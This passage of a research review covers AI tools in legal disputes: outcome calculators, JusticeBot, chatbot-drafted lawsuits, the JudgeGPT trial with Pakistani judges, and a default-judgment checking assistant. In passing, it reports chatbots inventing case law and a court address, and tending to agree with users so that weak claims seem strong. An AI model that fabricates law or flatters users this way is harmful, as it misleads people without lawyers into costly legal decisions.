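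The researchers built a calculator from about 5,000 concluded cases. It used only facts available when a worker files a claim, such as wage, length of service, weekly hours and the payments demanded. It therefore avoided a common flaw in prediction studies, which is using information that only becomes available later. Parties in the first round received a sheet with the legal minimum due, the probability of each of five endings (settlement, judgment with payment, judgment without payment, the worker dropping the case, or the case expiring) and the average payout for each. A trained team member spent about five minutes explaining the numbers and told the parties that they were averages from past cases.

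In that round, about 11 per cent of cases with a forecast settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 6 per cent of those without one. In a second round, held at first hearings, settlements rose by 3.9 percentage points from a base of 16 per cent, which fell just short of statistical significance on its own. A leaflet advertising the court's free conciliation service had no effect, which suggests that the forecast itself made the difference.

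Across both rounds, the forecast raised same-day settlement by about 13 percentage points when the worker attended but had no effect when only the lawyer did. Sadka and colleagues infer that lawyers did not pass the information on. Private lawyers usually took 30 per cent of the payout and often had more than 30 cases open, so they could risk waiting for a judgment when a client with one case and no wages could not. The difference between the groups remained about 42 months later.

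These workers had lawyers, but a third round involved dismissed workers who came to the court for information before hiring one. Within two months, 39 per cent of those without a forecast had settled, and the forecast raised that share by 6.4 percentage points. Workers who received it were also less likely to report trouble paying bills or buying food.

It is less clear whether they got better deals. In the first two rounds, the extra settlements mostly replaced judgments that would have left the worker with nothing. Average payouts in pesos did not change significantly, but on a scale that gives small sums more weight, workers who attended the hearing did better with a forecast. Most likely, people with weak cases got a modest sum sooner and those with strong cases gained little.

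The forecasts also changed workers' beliefs only slightly. Workers in the third round put their chance of winning at 89 per cent before seeing the sheet and lowered it by six points afterwards. The calculator's average for earlier cases had been 41 per cent in one round and 33 per cent in the other. A website might change even fewer minds, because no one would be there to explain its numbers.

### Tools built for the public

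JusticeBot, which the Cyberjustice Laboratory at the Université de Montréal built with Quebec's housing tribunal, shows users how judges decided similar cases instead of forecasting an outcome. For example, a landlord whose tenant often pays late chooses that problem from a list and must then say whether the tenant is "frequently" late. The Civil Code of Quebec doesn't define the word, so JusticeBot shows summaries of how judges have applied it. Judges found that a tenant who was late seven times in twelve months was frequently late, but that another who was late twice in three months was not. JusticeBot then asks whether the lateness caused the landlord serious harm. If the landlord answers yes to both questions, the final page explains that the law may allow an end to the lease, lists what judges did in similar cases and sets out the next steps, which include negotiating, seeing a lawyer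 and filing a claim.

Legal experts wrote these questions by reading judgments and recording the steps that judges follow. For bedbug cases they found steps that are missing from the legislation, such as checking whether the landlord responded quickly and whether the tenant cooperated. A tenant who reaches those questions learns to keep the emails that show when she reported the bugs, which she would not learn from a forecast of 60 per cent alone.

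Westermann and Benyekhlef left prediction out of their tool because their earlier attempt to forecast housing decisions with machine learning had gone badly. People used the tool more than 20,000 times between July 2021 and May 2023. In a survey, about 63 per cent of respondents said it gave them the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89 per cent said they would recommend it. However, only 35 people answered, and users who found the tool unhelpful had little reason to finish it and fill in the survey. Over a 60-day period, 52 per cent of tenants and of landlords chose "Other" from the list of problems, so the tool did not cover the problems of about half its users. The developers reply that these people lose little, since they spend an average of 30 seconds on the site, and that thousands of them have described their problem, which helps the team decide what to add.

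The Solution Explorer is the first step in bringing a claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online tribunal that handles small claims up to $5,000 and several other kinds of dispute. It asks simple questions, gives free legal information and offers templates for letters to the other side. If the problem remains, it directs the user to the right claim form. It doesn't estimate the chance of winning. People used it 35,146 times in the year to March 2025, according to the tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025).

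MyOpenCourt, from the Conflict Analytics Lab at Queen's University in Ontario, comes closer to a true forecast. Dismissed workers answer questions about their job, and the service estimates the notice or pay that a court would award. Another tool on the site estimates whether a court would treat a person as an employee or an independent contractor. Both questions suit forecasting because they come up often and depend on a fairly short list of facts that workers know, such as their age and length of service.

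Some Chinese courts offer a litigation-risk assessment to people who are considering a lawsuit. The user answers questions online or at a courthouse terminal and receives a report on risks such as missing evidence or an expired time limit. Some versions also give a likely outcome. A warning about a time limit can save someone a wasted fee. But an overloaded court benefits when people decide not to sue, so its own assessment needs closer checking than one from an independent body. A sound test of the tool would count people with good claims who decide not to sue, as well as the filings avoided.

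In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, announced a case against DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". The Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether its software performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal services. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, and the Commission made the order final in early 2025. The service mainly produced documents and letters, so the case provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts. But it does show that customers can't judge such a product by using it, because people who need one usually can't tell a good legal letter from a bad one.

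### One predicted outcome or a range of past cases

A forecasting tool can give a single answer or list how similar cases ended. Suppose ten past cases closely resemble the tenant's, and five of those claimants received 4,000 while the other five received nothing. A forecast of 2,000 is correct as an average, but nobody received that amount. From the list, she could see that she has an even chance of getting nothing, which matters a great deal if she has to borrow the 600.

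Past cases are also easier to question than a forecast given as a single number. A tenant can read a decision and notice that the earlier claimant had photographs and she has none. She cannot tell from the number which of her facts produced it.

But a list of past cases can mislead too. JusticeBot displays up to five cases in which a judge found that a legal condition applied and up to five in which a judge found that it did not. A reader could easily take five on each side to mean even odds, but the experts pick the cases as illustrations, and judges may have ruled one way nine times in ten. Lists of judgments also leave out most disputes that settled. Of the small claims that the Civil Resolution Tribunal closed in 2024/25, 23 per cent ended in a final decision on the merits. Another 47 per cent ended by agreement or withdrawal, and 22 per cent ended in a default judgment (one given because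 the other side did not respond) or a ruling against a party who broke the rules.

Mexico City's calculator combined the two approaches by giving the probability and average payout of each outcome. This seems the most useful format for someone deciding whether to accept an offer, provided that the data are good and somebody explains them. A few real cases beside the numbers would help users see whether their dispute is typical.

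### One side of the story

A lay user can describe only the facts she knows and thinks are relevant. Many Mexican employers have new staff sign an undated letter of resignation, then fill in the date if they dismiss them. A worker who forgot that letter, or didn't realise what it was, would get a forecast for a much stronger case than the one the court would hear.

Medvedeva and McBride cite research in which the way people set out the facts materially changed a system's performance. They add that a tool for applicants would have to work from one side's account, often in the applicant's own language.

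JusticeBot's guided questions reduce the problem by asking about facts that the user might not think to mention. But they also require the user to make some of the hardest judgments. A landlord, for example, has to decide whether the harm was "serious", as a judge would. Medvedeva and McBride make this objection to a system for the European Court of Human Rights, whose users had to answer questions that only a judge can settle with authority. Westermann and Benyekhlef accept that a wrong answer can lead to inaccurate information. They call the extra work for the user a deliberate trade-off, and say that even a user who misjudges the case learns what steps are available. This defence is fair as long as the tool presents its final page as the result of the user's own assumptions.

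### Claims that people never bring

A forecast can also discourage people with good claims from filing. A tool that learns from past cases tends to be least reliable for unusual claims, because few past cases resemble them. The 25 claimants in the earlier example had winning cases but received a forecast of "lose". If people like them never file, their claims produce no judgments, and the next version of the tool learns from even fewer successful claims like theirs.

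Usage figures for the Solution Explorer cannot show whether people settled their disputes or abandoned them. Only 25 per cent of its uses in 2024/25 led to a claim, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal takes to suggest that many people resolved their disputes independently. That may be true, but others may have given up, used the tool more than once or found that the tribunal could not hear their problem. The rate also varies by type of dispute, with about 28 new claims per 100 uses in small claims and about 14 in condominium disputes. In one month of 2026, the tribunal reported 635 new small claims against 2,065 uses, or about 31 per 100.

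The tribunal's survey doesn't show what happened to the Solution Explorer's users, because it goes only to people already in the process, and just 4 per cent of them replied. In Mexico City, the researchers telephoned workers two weeks and two months after their visit, reached 89 per cent of them at least once and asked whether they had sued, settled or dropped the matter. Similar calls to the Solution Explorer's users would show what happened to them.

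Supporters can answer that people without any tool also drop good claims, as the Canadian study suggests, and that a tool that explains people's rights could prompt more good claims than its pessimistic forecasts discourage. Whether it does depends on the design. A person whose problem JusticeBot does not cover gets a message saying so and is no worse off. A prediction model usually returns a number for any claim, even an unusual one, so its developers need to add a way for it to give no forecast.

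Forecasts can also make low payments seem normal. Workers in the Mexican court's past cases collected, on average, about half of the legal minimum, partly because many could not prove wages paid in cash and firms found ways to avoid paying. A calculator built on those cases presents the shortfall as what a worker should expect. Sadka and colleagues acknowledge this and compare their forecast to telling parents what local schooling is worth, which helps them choose but does not improve the schools. This defence is persuasive for a worker who needs money this month, but it is weaker for a court-wide policy, because firms that know workers will settle for half have less reason to pay in full.

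### Who gains more from better forecasts

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that "repeat players", such as insurers and large landlords, have lasting advantages over people who go to court once. More than 80 per cent of the Mexican workers were using the court for the first time. Forecasting could add to the repeat players' advantages. A landlord with hundreds of past disputes knows what it paid in private settlements, which don't appear in public files, and can check a tool's forecasts against its own results. It can then settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the rest. Over time, this shapes the judgments from which other people's tools learn.

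A free public tool gives a newcomer to litigation knowledge closer to what the other side already has. The Mexican results suggest that this can matter, since the forecast had an effect only when the worker personally received it. Both sides can use the tools, though, and 35 per cent of JusticeBot's users were landlords. A landlord with one flat may need the help as much as a tenant does. A public tool adds little for a company with its own data and lawyers, so the greater risk to lay people probably comes from private forecasts that they never see.

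## What has happened when people without lawyers used AI?

Most of the evidence on lay people's use of AI in legal disputes concerns general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people use to draft legal papers and judge their chances. Because it doesn't cover purpose-built predictors like the Mexico City calculator, it is only indirect evidence on whether a forecast helps people settle or sue wisely. But chatbots already reach far more people than any forecasting tool built for a court.

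"Access to justice" can mean getting into court, being heard there, or getting what one is legally owed. A person can get into court without being heard if they file a lawsuit and lose it before anyone has examined the facts. Chatbots have probably helped more people get into court, but there is much less evidence that they have helped people get a favorable result.

### Getting into court

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined records of more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed since late 2004. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, which follow different patterns. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of the remaining cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4 per cent in fiscal year 2023, which ended ten months after ChatGPT's release. It then rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The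 number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

Nearly all the extra cases were brought by self-represented plaintiffs, who filed 39,167 cases in 2025, about twice the earlier average. Cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 a year to 3,896. The growth was concentrated in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the early work is writing an account of what happened. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

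The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer stayed roughly level, so most of the new litigants without lawyers probably would not have sued otherwise. Some may instead have chosen to go without a lawyer, while other clients took their place.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same in about 2.8 million filings. Plaintiffs represented themselves in 11.3 per cent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 per cent after it. The share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before the release and by about three points a year afterwards.

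### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that it did. Everyone gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no group without it to compare. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners' petitions as a substitute. In 89 federal districts, they compared the change in self-representation among prisoners with the change in all other civil cases:

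effect = (change in other cases) − (change in prisoners' petitions).

Comparing self-representation outside prison with prisoners' petitions cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a new way of recording cases in a clerk's office. From 2022 to 2025, self-representation outside prison rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 points after adjusting for an earlier drift between the two groups.

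Prisoners are an imperfect comparison. About nine in ten already represented themselves, so that share had little room to rise, and its slight fall makes the estimate larger. The comparison also can't rule out causes that affect only people outside prison, such as consumer debt. Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause. They work for a company that publishes tests of legal AI, but their findings about the courts don't depend on those tests.

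Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that Shah and Levy overlooked older reasons why people go to court alone. Filings with and without lawyers began to rise in 2021, after a dip during the pandemic and before ChatGPT existed. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law adds that self-represented filings rose by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, during an earlier period of hardship, and grew from 10 to 14 per cent of the docket.

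The number of filings may have started rising in 2021, but Zhang and colleagues found that the self-represented share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent every year from 2005 to 2022, including the years for which Georgetown Law reports 14 per cent. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites official figures for a smaller rise of nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, after the financial crisis.

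The number of self-represented defendants has fallen, which suggests that debt collectors are not driving the recent increase. The new self-represented plaintiffs don't seem poorer as a group either. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers may not appear and a claim is a one-page form, which fits the idea that AI matters most where drafting is the obstacle. Hardship could still be a contributing cause, because people in financial trouble also sue, for example to stop a foreclosure.

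Georgetown Law's point about federal enforcement is harder to answer. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency that polices lenders, had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70 per cent of its lawyers. People who once relied on the government to sue may be suing for themselves, and civil rights is one of the areas where self-representation has grown most. The drop in enforcement cannot explain the rise in fiscal 2024, which ended before the administration changed, but no study separates its effect from that of AI in 2025.

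Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet shown whether AI is producing lawsuits that would not otherwise have come to court. He is right, but the timing, the types of case and the spread across the country make AI the most likely cause of a large part of the increase. The size of that part is unknown.

### How many complaints did AI help to write?

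Shah and Levy also ran a random sample of 200 complaints from each year, 2019 to 2026, through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 per cent of those from 2023, 3.5 per cent from 2024, 10.5 per cent from 2025 and 18 per cent from early 2026. Georgetown Law describes the sample as filings by self-represented people, but it also includes lawyers' complaints and probably has too few from people without lawyers.

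Georgetown Law objects that such detectors are unreliable because they wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. It also objects that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal documents. However, the detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints from the same courts, which is good evidence that false alarms are rare on these documents. It could still be missing AI text, so the true share could be higher.

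Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) gives stronger grounds for caution. It reports that one detector flagged between 10 and 98 per cent of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The researchers then built a better test from filings that judges had criticised for fictitious citations, which almost certainly involved AI, and used it to adjust the detectors. After the adjustment, they found signs of AI drafting in almost none of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2022 and in more than a third of those from 2026.

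KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share in San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases, and says AI drafting was especially common among people without lawyers. The growth is therefore well established, but any single percentage depends heavily on the method used to measure it.

### Being heard

Self-represented cases now involve more activity, as measured by docket entries, which are items on a court's record of a case, such as motions, orders and hearing dates. By the second quarter of 2025, these cases had 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before the arrival of AI. Entries per case rose by 38 per cent, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies that the number of cases per court rose by about 87 per cent (1.38 × 1.87 ≈ 2.58). Entries per case also rose in cases with lawyers, by 23 per cent.

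Courts did not resolve self-represented cases any faster. The share that ended within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. Shah and Levy conclude that the load on judges has grown. Georgetown Law objects to the word "burden", arguing that using it blames people for turning to the only help they can afford and ignores the companies that file debt claims in bulk. The objection has some merit, because lawyers are filing more documents too. Docket entries are also a crude measure of work, since a scheduling notice counts as much as a long motion.

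Extra filings do not necessarily mean that a judge considers more of what a person has to say. Cohen-Sasson examined this using 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes, and scored each complaint for three features common in AI prose: even sentence lengths, words that chatbots use often and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints written freely instead of on a court form, the share with a high score rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

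These complaints look more like a lawyer's work, with about six legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the other complaints from the same period. Yet among cases that have finished, 47.8 per cent of the flagged ones ended at the earliest stage, generally before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged cases and 53.6 per cent of the others.

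The score is only an indirect sign of AI use, because some people write that way without AI and others use a chatbot without it showing in their text. Many recent cases are also still open, and they might end differently from the ones that have closed.

The plaintiff's name was new to the sample in 79 per cent of flagged complaints and 70 per cent of the others, so habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. Cohen-Sasson argues that taking part can matter in itself for a newcomer, and that a person whose claim a judge dismisses is better placed than one who never reached a court. This is persuasive when the judge explains what was wrong with the claim, but less so when the case ends because the plaintiff missed a procedural step.

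Some people have used AI to get courts to consider their claims seriously. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and organisations before suing four universities that had rejected his son. None would take the cases, so he and his son drafted the complaints with AI. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits. His job probably makes him better than most people at using such software.

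### Getting what the law entitles one to

The table gives Shah and Levy's figures for self-represented cases that ended within 180 days.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by the judge | 60% | 63% |
| Settled | 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | under 1% | under 1% |

Shah and Levy read this as little change. Georgetown Law emphasises that losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three, and says that improving outcomes would undermine the complaint about burdens on courts. But most dismissals are also defeats for a plaintiff, and dismissals and losses together fell only from 79 to 76 per cent, a small improvement at best. The figures also leave out cases that lasted longer than 180 days, which may include many of the stronger claims.

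The totals are more encouraging than the percentages. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so more people probably received something. Nobody knows how the amounts compare with what they would have received under the law, because the court data do not record the settlement terms.

Among cases that ended in a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of those whose complaints Cohen-Sasson flagged as AI-written and 8.4 per cent of the others. The flagged group had only 47 cases, of which plaintiffs won three, so the sample is too small to tell whether AI made winning more or less likely.

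Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons why a more polished complaint might do worse. Federal courts want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot can supply citations more easily than facts about the user's life. Because drafting is easier, people may also file weak claims they would once have abandoned. And chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could persuade someone that a poor claim is a good one. The data cannot show which of these explanations is right. They also don't show that a given plaintiff would have done better without AI, because the flagged and unflagged complaints came from different people with different claims.

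James Tyminski, an Ohio defence lawyer, described a case to Law360 Pulse that fits the first explanation. A woman suing his firm's client filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he believes AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed the case. Tyminski thought she would have recovered something with a lawyer, and as opposing counsel he had little reason to overstate the strength of her claim. Many people, however, would realistically have no help at all without a chatbot.

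All these outcome figures come from federal courts, which are harder for a beginner than most. State and local courts handle more than 90 per cent of US civil cases under simpler rules, but there are no comparable results for them. Many people in those courts need help as defendants, for example to answer a debt claim that the creditor would otherwise win by default. The federal increase is almost entirely among plaintiffs, so it provides almost no evidence about helping defendants.

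### What users say about the help they got

Many disputes never reach a court, and the main evidence about those is what people choose to report. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI on a real legal matter, along with 5,341 replies. The accounts date from January 2023 to January 2026 and come from three legal forums and three AI forums. About 77 per cent involved drafting, 40 per cent legal research and 33 per cent strategy or negotiation.

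A letter that looks official can get results without a lawsuit. One person reported that a landlord waived a fee minutes after receiving a letter that cited the relevant law. Several said that a formal letter made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time. Court records don't capture this form of access to justice. However, a letter could have the same effect even if its legal claims were wrong.

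About 13 per cent of the accounts mentioned false law or invented citations. One user nearly failed to deliver court papers to a defendant because the chatbot had made up a court's address. Only 17.3 per cent of the accounts described checking the output with another model, a legal source or a professional. About a fifth asked other Reddit users for feedback before acting.

Owens and colleagues report that good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, although their breakdown by type of opponent suggests a ratio nearer 10 to 1. Both ratios depend more on who posts than on how well the advice works. People with good outcomes have more reason to post, and the researchers could not verify any result or exclude disguised advertising. The figure for checking could be too low, since some people may have checked without mentioning it.

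The accounts suggest that AI leaves some old disadvantages in place. Half of the 18 people facing an individual without a lawyer described a good outcome, compared with about a quarter of the 31 facing an individual who had one. But both groups are small, and an opponent with a lawyer may also have had a stronger case.

### Test questions that lawyers have already tidied up

Chatbots can score well on legal tests and still serve lay people badly. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that the leading tests measure how a model reasons after an expert has selected and organized the relevant facts. Much of a lawyer's skill lies in that preparation. A person without a lawyer may bury the key fact in a long story, leave it out or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Test scores therefore show what a model can do at its best, not how well it handles the poor information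 it may get from self-represented litigants.

Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which lay people and trained lawyers wrote claims from the same facts. The lay writers were worse at reporting legally relevant details, and retired judges who did not know who had written each claim generally rated the lay writers' claims lower. Another study they cite found that models given incomplete instructions filled the missing details with assumptions 41 per cent of the time.

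They also ran a small test of their own, with 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams and three of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. In one version they added a typing error every two, three or four words, and in others they surrounded the question with irrelevant sentences about scenery or scattered them through it. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. These models are far weaker than current ones, and better models may easily ignore such additions.

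Lou and Shin's broader argument does not depend on that test. They worry that stronger models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers can ask the careful questions that bring out a model's full ability, but this is still a prediction. Typing errors and scene-setting details are also the easier part of the problem, because the question still contains all the facts needed to answer it. A more demanding test would use accounts written by lay people, with important facts missing, and record whether the chatbot asked for those facts.

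## Do AI assistants make judges and court staff faster or better?

People without lawyers are filing more lawsuits, probably with the help of chatbots, and judges have to read them. Supporters of AI assistants for courts argue that the same technology can help judges keep up. A case often waits because the judge hasn't had time to read the papers, find the law and write a decision. If software shortens any of those tasks, judges can decide more cases without working longer hours or the government hiring more judges.

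Pakistan is a good place to test this argument because it has 2.26 million pending cases and too few judges, and its trial judges get little help with research or drafting. Its Supreme Court has called efficient case management with AI tools a constitutional responsibility, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI Integration in Pakistan's Criminal Justice System* (2026).

The argument that AI assistants speed up courts holds only if reading, research and writing delay cases. Trial judges also hear witnesses and record evidence, and an assistant that drafts text doesn't shorten hearings. Deciding more cases is not an improvement if the decisions get worse.

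### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and colleagues tested the argument with JudgeGPT, the chatbot that searches Pakistani judgments and statutes and answers with footnotes. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT account | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work |
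| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

Each course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised using JudgeGPT for research, summaries and drafting, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The control group also took a course, so that attendance alone would not explain a difference between the groups.

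The groups are unequal because the design changed during the study. According to the plan that Mehmood and colleagues filed in October 2024, they first randomly split 979 judges into two groups. They gave 487 judges JudgeGPT and the targeted course at once and made the other 492 wait until September as a comparison group. Another 580 judges then asked to join, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a generic group, a control group or another targeted group.

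Judges with targeted training used the AI assistant much more than judges with generic training. Forty weeks after getting access, those with targeted training had each logged in nearly 60 times and sent more than 200 prompts, compared with about 20 logins and fewer than 50 prompts for those with generic training. Mehmood and colleagues describe this as a fourfold difference.

About three months after the course, 55 per cent of the control judges said they used generative AI in their judicial work at least weekly, and the share was 13 percentage points higher among judges with targeted training. The trial therefore compares judges given a tailored assistant and a course with judges who used whatever public chatbots they had found themselves.

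### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, so the researchers could not see how many cases each judge decided. Instead, they calculated what share of each district's judges had received JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024. They then checked whether districts with a larger share resolved more cases in 2024, compared with their own figures for 2021 to 2023. In simplified form, the calculation is

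cases resolved = district's usual level + national change that year + β × (share trained, counted only in 2024).

The researchers also adjusted for the number of judges and vacancies, and estimated β at 9,239. In the median district, about 20 per cent of judges had received the training, which gives 9,239 × 0.2 ≈ 1,848 more cases a year than if none had. That is 6.3 per cent of the average district's 29,200 cases. A district at the 25th percentile, with about 6.7 per cent of its judges trained, would gain 616 cases a year.

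*Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes this as a jump of 6.3 per cent in the median district, but it is an estimate of how that district differs from one with no trained judges. It is also weaker evidence than the word "randomised" suggests. The control group took its course in 2025, after the figures end, so it plays no part in the estimate. The estimate also cannot separate the effect of the software from that of the course. Volunteers were chosen at random for early access, but the number of volunteers in each district was not random, and a district with many keen judges might have improved anyway. More and less exposed districts did not differ significantly before the trial, which is some reassurance.

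The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The average district has about 20 judges, so training 20 per cent of them means training four. If those four alone accounted for 1,848 extra cases, each resolved about 460 more a year, or 38 a month. These judges reported deciding about 115 cases a month before the trial, so their output would have risen by a third. They sent only about 200 prompts each in 40 weeks, or roughly one prompt for every two extra cases. This is a rough check, and some judges may have passed on what they learned to colleagues, but a short exchange with a chatbot seems unlikely to save enough work to finish two cases.

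The summary statistics list the average share of trained judges as 1.68 and the highest as 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If the calculation used those values, a few extreme districts could largely determine β. At a value of 48, the formula would predict about 443,000 extra cases in a single district, 15 times the average district's annual total.

Two of the researchers' own checks give the finding some support. The increase remains when they leave out any one region, and when they replace the share with the logarithm of the number of trained judges, which reduces the influence of extreme values. With all the adjustments, though, the second result is only weakly significant.

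The number of cases closed nationwide also varied widely, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and 5.0 million in 2024. The calculation removes changes common to every district but not those that affected some districts more than others. The trial gives some reason to think that trained judges resolved more cases, but the 6.3 per cent figure is unreliable.

Trained judges did not report shorter hours. They spent about as long on research each week as the control group and rated their workload no lower. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that the judges got more done in the same time. If so, the training benefited litigants rather than shortening the judges' working week.

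### Were the decisions any worse?

The number of appeals barely changed. At the median level of training, there were an estimated 0.17 or so fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, against an average of 19. This fall disappears under the strictest statistical corrections, but appeals did not rise along with the number of resolved cases.

Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality. Litigants may be unable to afford to appeal an unjust judgment, or may appeal a sound one out of stubbornness. Some appeals of cases decided late in 2024 may also have been filed in 2025, outside the period the data covers. The researchers counted appeals heard by another judge within the trial courts, and they expect it to take several years to learn how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

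They also collected about 4,000 judgments that participating judges had written before and after the trial and submitted as part of the course. Pangram, the detector that Shah and Levy used on US complaints, classified about 15 per cent of the text in the control group's judgments as AI-written. The share was 8.5 percentage points higher among judges who used JudgeGPT after targeted training. The judgments' length and readability hardly changed, and the researchers found no increase in biased language about women or religion.

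The researchers used another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to assess overall quality. It compared pairs of judgments by the same judge, one from before the experiment and one from after it, and chose the better one for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It chose the later judgment in about 59 per cent of pairs from judges with targeted training and 42 per cent of pairs from the control group. That difference is only weakly statistically significant, and one of the researchers' tests does not distinguish it from zero.

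*Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* reports that the team could not have legal experts evaluate so many judgments, so two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of 90 pairs without knowing which judgment came first. Excluding ties, the lawyers agreed with each other on 73 per cent of pairs and with the model on 70.6 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The model can therefore stand in for a lawyer about as well as another lawyer can, though lawyers often disagree about which judgment is better.

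The comparison has other limits. Judges may have submitted their best work, and a language model may rate prose more highly if a similar model helped to write it. Most importantly, neither a model nor a lawyer can determine from a judgment alone whether the judge believed the right witness, so a better-written judgment can still reach the wrong result.

### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

The researchers had a language model sort the judges' prompts by task. For the average judge, about 40 per cent of prompts were general legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a new family suit. Another 17 per cent were requests to improve text the judge had already written, 15 per cent to draft new text and 12 per cent to find statutes or precedents. In about 8 per cent, the judge asked how to decide a particular case.

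Targeted training moved judges towards improving and summarising text and away from general legal questions, though these remained the most common kind of prompt. The course had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. A judge can check a corrected paragraph by reading it, but can check an answer to a legal question only by doing the research again.

The researchers also sorted the prompts by how much of the thinking the judge left to the software. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided and wanted the software to write up or tidy the decision. In another fifth, the judge asked it to work out the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a business their late father may have owned, and asked "what should be the fate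 of case?" Another asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail.

Each trained judge sent about 200 prompts in 40 weeks, so a fifth is about one such request a week. The judges remained formally responsible for every decision, and some may have wanted only a second opinion after making up their minds. But the prompts do not show how closely a judge read the answer or whether it changed the result. This part of the trial should worry litigants most, because a person whose bail depends on the answer has no way of knowing that the judge asked.

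### Checking default judgments in Los Angeles

A team at Stanford University built an assistant for a much narrower job, checking creditors' requests for default judgments in debt collection cases. Defendants respond in only 6 per cent of these cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States, so court staff usually have to find any mistakes in the requests. They receive as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each. In that time they check more than a dozen legal requirements against a file, which averaged about 55 pages in the team's sample.

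Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgments to companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lenders. Three trained law students reviewed each case against a checklist, and the team took the majority view. The team found that the court should have refused 4 per cent of the requests outright, for example because the time limit for suing had passed. Another 10 per cent asked for too much money, and 32 per cent contained errors that the company should have corrected before the court granted them.

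The team estimates that the court may grant more than a thousand wrongful judgments of this kind each year. The 4 per cent figure comes from only seven or eight cases, so the true number could be considerably higher or lower. People subject to these judgments can lose part of their wages over a debt that the creditor could no longer legally collect.

The team's Default Assistant uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to check seven requirements, each divided into smaller questions. One requirement concerns the date of the defendant's last payment. The complaint must state the date, a sworn declaration must contain evidence for it, and the company must have sued within four years of it. The software handles each question in four steps:

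1. It converts the scanned papers into text and searches for the four or ten pages most relevant to the question.
2. The language model picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
3. A separate program looks for each quotation in the original file and discards any that it cannot find.
4. The model uses the remaining evidence to write "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.

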